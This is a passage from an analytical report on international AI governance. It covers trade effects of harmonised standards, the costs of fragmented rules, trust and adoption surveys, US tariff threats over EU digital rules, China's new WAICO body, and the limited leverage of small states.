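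The effect of mutual recognition on outside companies depends on whether the agreement has restrictive rules of origin, which limit its benefits to products made in member countries. In the example of the five countries, such rules would leave an outside company paying 300,000 euros while its rivals inside paid 60,000. Mattoo notes that a Brazilian orange that Portugal admits can be sold anywhere in the EU, but an engineer from Brazil who gets a licence in Portugal has to qualify again in other EU countries.

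The exact percentages are not very reliable. The draft's estimates imply that closed recognition agreements increased trade among their members about tenfold, which Chen and Mattoo attribute to there having been hardly any trade in those industries before. The agreements also mostly recognised testing, not whole rules. But other studies support the finding about harmonisation. *North-South Standards Harmonization and International Trade* (Cadot, Disdier and Fontagné, 2015) found that when trade agreements between rich and developing countries were based on regional standards, developing countries exported less to rich ones, and those that joined also traded less with developing countries outside the agreement.

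International standards seem to do less harm than regional ones. Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson (2007) found in *Help or Hindrance* that purely European standards reduced African exports of textiles and clothing to the EU, while European standards aligned with ISO's were less restrictive. That suggests an AI agreement built on ISO standards would restrict outsiders less than one built on European standards, unless the ISO committees had simply copied the European text.

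Even countries that join may not gain equally. Nagengast, Rios-Avila and Yotov found that the EU's single market raised trade among its members, but that exports from old members to new ones grew disproportionately. The single market includes far more than common standards, so the standards may not have caused these effects.

None of these studies covers AI. Once an AI company has paid to document and test a model, selling another copy adds little to its compliance costs. AI companies in developing countries may therefore suffer less from variable costs than clothing makers did. They would probably find the fixed costs harder to bear, because they have fewer customers to spread them over.

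Mattoo suggested two ways for the EU and the United States to protect countries outside a trade deal between them. They should extend any mutual recognition to products from all countries, and when they harmonise, start from the less strict of their standards unless there is credible evidence that it is inadequate. An AI treaty could easily include the first rule, but precautionary governments would resist the second because they want to act before such evidence exists.

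### The cost of differing rules

Nobody seems to have measured what differing AI rules cost the world economy. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that these differences raise compliance costs and legal uncertainty, but gives no estimate. The best figures are for rules on cross-border data transfers, which many AI services need. In 2025, the OECD and the WTO used a trade model to compare several scenarios.

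| If all countries did this | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted data flows fully | −4.5% | −8.5% |
| Split into rival blocs with different data rules | −0.9% | −1.8% |
| Dropped all rules on data flows | nearly −1% | just over −2% |
| Allowed data flows with safeguards | +1.8% | +3.6% |

In these simulations, having no rules costs about as much as splitting into rival blocs. Companies save on compliance, but the OECD estimates that they lose more because people trust cross-border business less. Open flows with safeguards help low-income and lower-middle-income countries most, raising their GDP by more than 4%.

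The figures support the argument for common rules, but only for data. They depend on the model's estimate of how much safeguards increase trust. They also assume that every country changes its rules, so they do not show what an outsider would gain or lose if other countries changed their rules and it did not.

A 2025 survey of 158 firms on AI and trade, by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, suggests a more modest effect. Of the firms using AI, 64% expected differing data-protection rules to affect what they spend on compliance by at least 5%. Only 7% of responses named differences between countries' rules as a challenge in adopting AI, while 19% named uncertainty about regulation and 14% a lack of skills. A country that wants its companies to use more AI might therefore achieve more by settling its own rules than by matching its neighbours'.

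Data restrictions seem to reduce people's use of foreign AI products. In *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, Sun and Trefler (2023) studied mobile apps and found that AI greatly increased an app's number of foreign users. The effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data. The users' own countries impose those restrictions, so an AI treaty among other governments would not remove them.

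Small companies have the most trouble with conflicting rules, and ProMarket adds that some AI firms may respond by leaving a market. A small country with unusual rules faces a greater risk of this than a large one, because developers lose fewer sales by leaving it. A small country outside a treaty may therefore copy a common standard even if it dislikes parts of it.

Fragmentation can also make products less safe. Digital Watch's *OECD warns on cybersecurity regulation fragmentation* describes a policy paper's warning that overlapping cybersecurity rules may divert resources from security work. If an AI company's few safety specialists spend their time rewriting the same report for five regulators, they have less time to test the model.

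### From rules to trust to use

Guterres argues that common rules help countries adopt AI by building trust, and Kratsios agrees that adoption depends on trust. For an international agreement to increase adoption this way, rules would have to build trust, trust would have to increase use, and the international rules would have to add to the effect of national rules.

People say that rules would reassure them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as human oversight, independent checks or compliance with international standards. But people do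 not always predict accurately how they will react to a rule.

In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2022), Bauer and colleagues followed a panel of people in Germany before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They also ran an experiment in which some of the panel received information about the law. Neither method showed that the law had increased trust in the organisations that collect people's data.

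A visible label may build more trust than a law people rarely notice. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The situations were hypothetical, though, and people who see such labels every day may stop noticing them.

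It is also unclear how far trust increases use. In the KPMG survey, people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones (57% compared with 39%) and also used it more. This is only a correlation. People may trust AI because they have used it and found it helpful, and both trust and use may be higher where people expect AI to improve their prospects. Across all countries, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so a good many people use AI without trusting it.

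Trust probably matters more to a hospital choosing diagnostic software than to a student asking a chatbot for help, but organisations also have to consider what rules will cost them. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand American managers and showed some of them, chosen at random, information about possible AI regulations. Those managers considered safety and transparency more important, but also said they were less likely to adopt AI. The survey measured intentions rather than actual decisions, and managers might worry less about regulation that had been in force for several years.

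If greater trust did increase AI use, the benefits could be considerable. An OECD working paper, *AI meets trade*, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly can still gain by importing cheaper goods from those that adopt it faster, but they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive.

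Surveys show some demand for international rules in particular. Gillespie and colleagues found that 76% of people wanted international AI laws, compared with 69% who wanted regulation by their national government. But trust in international rules is likely to depend on who writes them. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A treaty led by Washington and Beijing, like the MIRI draft, might therefore do little to reassure people elsewhere.

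Trust in national regulators ranges from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. An international rule might add the most trust where people think their own government will regulate badly. No experiment seems to have tested this by showing some people a national AI certificate and others an international one.

The best indirect evidence comes from trade. Schmidt and Steingress found that harmonised standards increased trade mainly by raising demand, and only to a small extent by lowering costs. French exporters sold larger quantities even though their prices rose slightly, which would be odd if harmonisation had mostly made exporting cheaper. Buyers may have felt surer of foreign products that met a standard they knew. But they may simply have wanted products that worked with the ones they already had, which is a matter of compatibility rather than trust.

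### Trade agreements instead of a treaty

Governments that want common AI rules can agree on them regionally without waiting for a global treaty. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that regional groups can move faster because they have fewer members with more similar aims. They can also write AI rules into trade agreements, so that a government that breaks the rules may lose access to a market. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, for instance, have blocked the chatbot Grok because people used it to make deepfakes, a shared concern that a regional rule could address.

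Singapore and Australia have had a digital economy agreement since December 2020. It only encourages the two governments to cooperate on AI and develop ethical frameworks for it, but its rules on data are binding. Neither government may generally stop businesses from sending data to the other country or require them to keep it on local computers. The Lowy Institute suggests making AI rules binding in the same way and extending the model to larger trade agreements.

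The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is preparing a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a treaty that will include terms on AI. In October 2025, its members announced that they had substantially concluded the negotiations and planned to sign in 2026. ASEAN has so far preferred voluntary guidance on AI. According to the Lowy Institute, that approach gives poorer members room to catch up but leads each country to take its own approach. Singapore has designed its AI Verify testing toolkit to work with other countries' rules.

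Few trade agreements deal with AI by name. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* (2024) counted six bilateral ones, so researchers measuring effects have to use a broader definition. Sisto and van der Marel, in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, counted 537 "AI-related" terms in 137 trade agreements, including terms on data protection, source code and customs duties on electronic transmissions. They compared trade in industries that use more and less AI. Binding terms were associated with about 13% more trade in AI-intensive industries, and non-binding terms with about 12%.

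If that is right, governments could get most of the trade benefits without making the AI terms binding. But these non-binding terms were part of otherwise binding trade agreements, and a government may take a promise to cooperate more seriously when it also has market access to protect. A summit declaration might not have the same effect. The result also concerns trade, and a voluntary promise good enough for trade may be too weak to prevent dangerous AI.

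Regional agreements could also create new fragmentation if each group writes different rules. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a study of 327 policy documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, gives a more hopeful account. It describes these forums as taking a flexible "third path" in which countries work towards the same safety outcomes in ways that suit local needs. Unless these countries accept each other's methods, however, an African company selling in Southeast Asia could be shut out of the market, like the developing-country exporters in Chen and Mattoo's data.

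Trade agreements can spread precautionary rules, but they can also limit them. Under the Singapore–Australia agreement, neither government may demand a company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software, although regulators can still ask for it in a specific investigation. Either government might therefore break the agreement if it required companies to hand over source code for inspection before selling any high-risk AI system.

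## Can outside governments change or resist the rules?

Outside governments can change or resist international AI rules if they have a large market or control technology that others need. The United States and China have both, but most other countries have neither, so they have to act in groups or play those two countries off against each other.

### Bargaining, refusing and joining late

A government has the most influence while negotiators are still writing a treaty, because other countries may weaken the text to win its signature. The United States weakened the Council of Europe convention's duties on private companies this way, and still has not ratified the convention. A country whose signature nobody needs would probably win far fewer concessions.

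Refusing to ratify gives a country the most influence when the treaty cannot take effect without it. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

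If an AI treaty needed ratification by countries with more than half of the computing power used to train advanced AI, the United States could block it alone, since it has about three-quarters. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications, so no single country can block it by refusing to ratify.

A country that joins late can sometimes limit its duties through a reservation. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it reserved the right to decide case by case whether to appear before the International Court of Justice. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows no reservations apart from its federal clause, so countries that join later must accept nearly all of a text that others wrote.

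### American threats against European digital rules

A country can also use trade to punish governments for rules it dislikes. The main American tool for this is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Section 301 became more important to President Trump after the Supreme Court struck down his biggest tariffs, which he had imposed under a different law.

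The tariffs need not fall on technology. They may hurt European exporters with no connection to the dispute, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Those exporters then have a reason to ask Brussels for looser digital rules.

Trump has threatened retaliation over digital rules and taxes repeatedly since returning to office:

| Date | Threat | What prompted it |
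|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Tariffs | Foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations |
| August 2025 | Tariffs and limits on chip exports | Foreign digital taxes and regulations |
| September 2025 | A Section 301 investigation | An EU fine of €2.95 billion on Google |
| June 2026 | 100% tariffs on French wine and on goods from EU countries planning digital taxes | Taxes on large technology companies |
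| July 2026 | A Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff | An EU fine of €890 million on Google |

The Yicai article describes the threat over French wine, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the wider threat over digital taxes. None of the five threats was mainly about the AI Act.

The July dispute began with the Digital Markets Act. Stanciuc reported on 21 July that American lawmakers wanted a Section 301 trade investigation into that act and the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms (*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later, the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty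 for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

On 24 July, Trump announced the investigation and predicted that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed". Euronews' *Nach Google-Strafe* (2026) reported that the EU sought talks. As of early December, the United States does not seem to have formally opened the case.

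Greer's office, the USTR, proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in November 2026, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). It based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies (USTR, 2026), so the proposal is not evidence of retaliation over digital rules. The United States could still offer to lower the tariff in return for changes to those rules.

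Similar pressure worked much faster on Canada. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks because of Canada's tax on large technology companies, and two days later Canada agreed to drop it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends only about a fifth of its exports there. After more than a year of US threats, the EU fined Google again. Brazil has faced a formal USTR case under Section 301 since July 2025, which includes its digital trade practices.

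### Did the threats soften the AI Act?

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules after months of American pressure, but nobody has shown that the pressure caused the delay. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so the American threats of August and September 2025 might explain the proposal, but those of 2026 cannot. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration.

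The EU's own reasons for the delay, mainly late standards and slow national preparations, are credible, because the standards bodies had missed their deadline. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned about the burden of EU technology rules in a 2024 report for the Commission, before Trump won his second term.

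The EU's choice of which rules to postpone also fits its own explanation better. It delayed the high-risk rules, which affect many European employers, banks and manufacturers. The rules for general-purpose models matter more to large American developers, but those rules took effect on schedule, as did the Commission's power to enforce them. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have delayed those first.

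American pressure may still have helped European critics of the Act win, but European companies and officials had enough reasons of their own to seek a delay.

A treaty would have made it harder for the EU to delay the AI Act. The EU could change the Act's dates by itself, but if it had promised the same dates to other countries in a treaty, it would have needed their agreement or risked a breach. Threats against one party might therefore achieve less under a treaty than under a domestic law. But an outside government that weakened a treaty during negotiations would weaken it for every party at once.

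### What the United States will accept

The United States does not reject every international text on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the EU and every member of the G7 group of rich democracies. The United States had refused to join the statement from the previous summit, in Paris.

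The New Delhi text was easier for Washington to accept because it refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and focuses on spreading the benefits of AI. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about risks, and Brookings describes a gradual move since then towards adoption and development. India encouraged that move as host, which suggests that a country can influence an international agenda without being one of the two leading AI powers. But the declaration imposes no duties, so India had less to negotiate over than the drafters of a treaty would.

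Trump's remarks in November 2026 similarly leave room for voluntary measures. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

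If the condition about China is sincere, the United States might be more willing to accept limits that bind both countries than limits that bind only itself. But the second remark appears to rule out most binding rules, and neither remark explains how another government could tell an acceptable guardrail from robust regulation.

### China's rival organisation

China has responded to Western-led rules by setting up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and others (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Several more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University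 (2026).

The agreement had 38 signatories by November. It needs three ratifications to enter into force, though news reports often call the signatories members. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) noted that China was the first to approve it.

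The international law professor Magliveras (2026) goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is meant to make AI more widely available, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks. It will cover only civilian AI. Any state can apply to join, but the organisation's Council, in which all members sit, must approve the application. Brazil, China and the African signatories could not have signed the Council of Europe's convention.

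The Council will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, a meeting would need 26 members, and 18 of those could pass a decision. With only three members, two could meet, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras thinks that starting with so few would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

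None of the functions Magliveras lists for WAICO lets it make members regulate AI. It is supposed to "align and coordinate" their strategies, rules and technical standards. He suggests that it could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but it would need a clearer grant of power than those functions contain. Members' definite duties are administrative, such as paying annual contributions and giving at least a year's notice before leaving.

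WAICO's appeal lies more in access to technology than in caution. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová says WAICO looks mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 worries that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal, but he calls China's leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

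A small country can sign agreements with both camps. Georgia has signed the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. If their standards diverged, however, Georgian companies might have to meet both.

### Countries with little leverage

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body examined which countries took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none.

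Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but more countries now take part in something:

| Initiative | Participation | Can it impose obligations? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed, and the EU has ratified | On its parties, once in force |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | On its members, mostly administrative |
| New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations | No |
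| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | No |

These numbers do not measure influence. A country that sends one official to a meeting counts as much as one that drafted the text.

The UN General Assembly created the last two bodies in August 2025. The Assembly is where small states have the most voting power, because each country has one vote and none has a veto. In February 2026, it appointed the Panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the Assembly cannot order states to regulate AI, so losing the vote placed no duty on the United States.

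The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the Panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human-rights violations and growing harm to women and children. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for building countries' AI skills, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. He is stepping down, so whether these efforts continue will depend partly on the next Secretary-General.

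Hickok and colleagues, who work with the advocacy group CAIDP, call the UN a leading force in AI governance. Magliveras thinks it has achieved little of substance and says that neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can lead to binding rules. He is right that neither can make law, but the Panel could still affect what the law requires. The International Court of Justice relied on reports by the UN's climate panel when it described states' duties on climate change. If states have a duty to take care that AI does not cause serious harm abroad, a report by the Panel would make it harder for them to say they didn't know about the risk.

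Smaller groups of countries can also write their own rules. Members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, have started negotiating an AI treaty, according to Zawya's *Digital Cooperation Organization concludes 5th General Assembly*. Members would have more say over this treaty's rules than over those of a treaty they joined late. But they could only make a foreign company sell to them on their terms by threatening to keep it out of their markets, which are mostly small.

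### Do suppliers constrain small states more than treaties?

Dependence on American or Chinese technology probably limits most countries' choices more than any existing AI treaty does, because replacing a supplier of advanced chips is harder than staying out of a treaty. Brookings considers it infeasible for most countries to produce everything they need for AI themselves.

Suppliers' governments can change the terms without asking customers. In August 2025, Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Blablová describes American policy as confusing and quick to change, citing the brief use of export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A hospital that had built its software on such a model could lose access to the model because of a US decision, even if the hospital's own government had signed no treaty.

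Dependence on China may take effect more gradually. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through official documents. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes it as an open question whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

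But dependent countries still have some freedom, as the three Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok showed. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China deteriorate. It can also adapt the model to its own languages and rules. It would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than it would need to train one.

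Competition between the United States and China also helps, because a country that can credibly switch suppliers can resist pressure from either. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American technology as a way for countries to gain "strategic autonomy", and the United States offered financing and help with deployment. China offers training places. Brookings recommends that countries find out where they are most dependent, use several suppliers, and buy systems that work with one another.

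That option would disappear if both suppliers joined a treaty like the MIRI draft and stopped selling AI chips to outsiders. A small country that depends on them would then have a reason to obey the treaty. So the comparison between treaties and dependence holds only for today's agreements, which let the suppliers keep competing.
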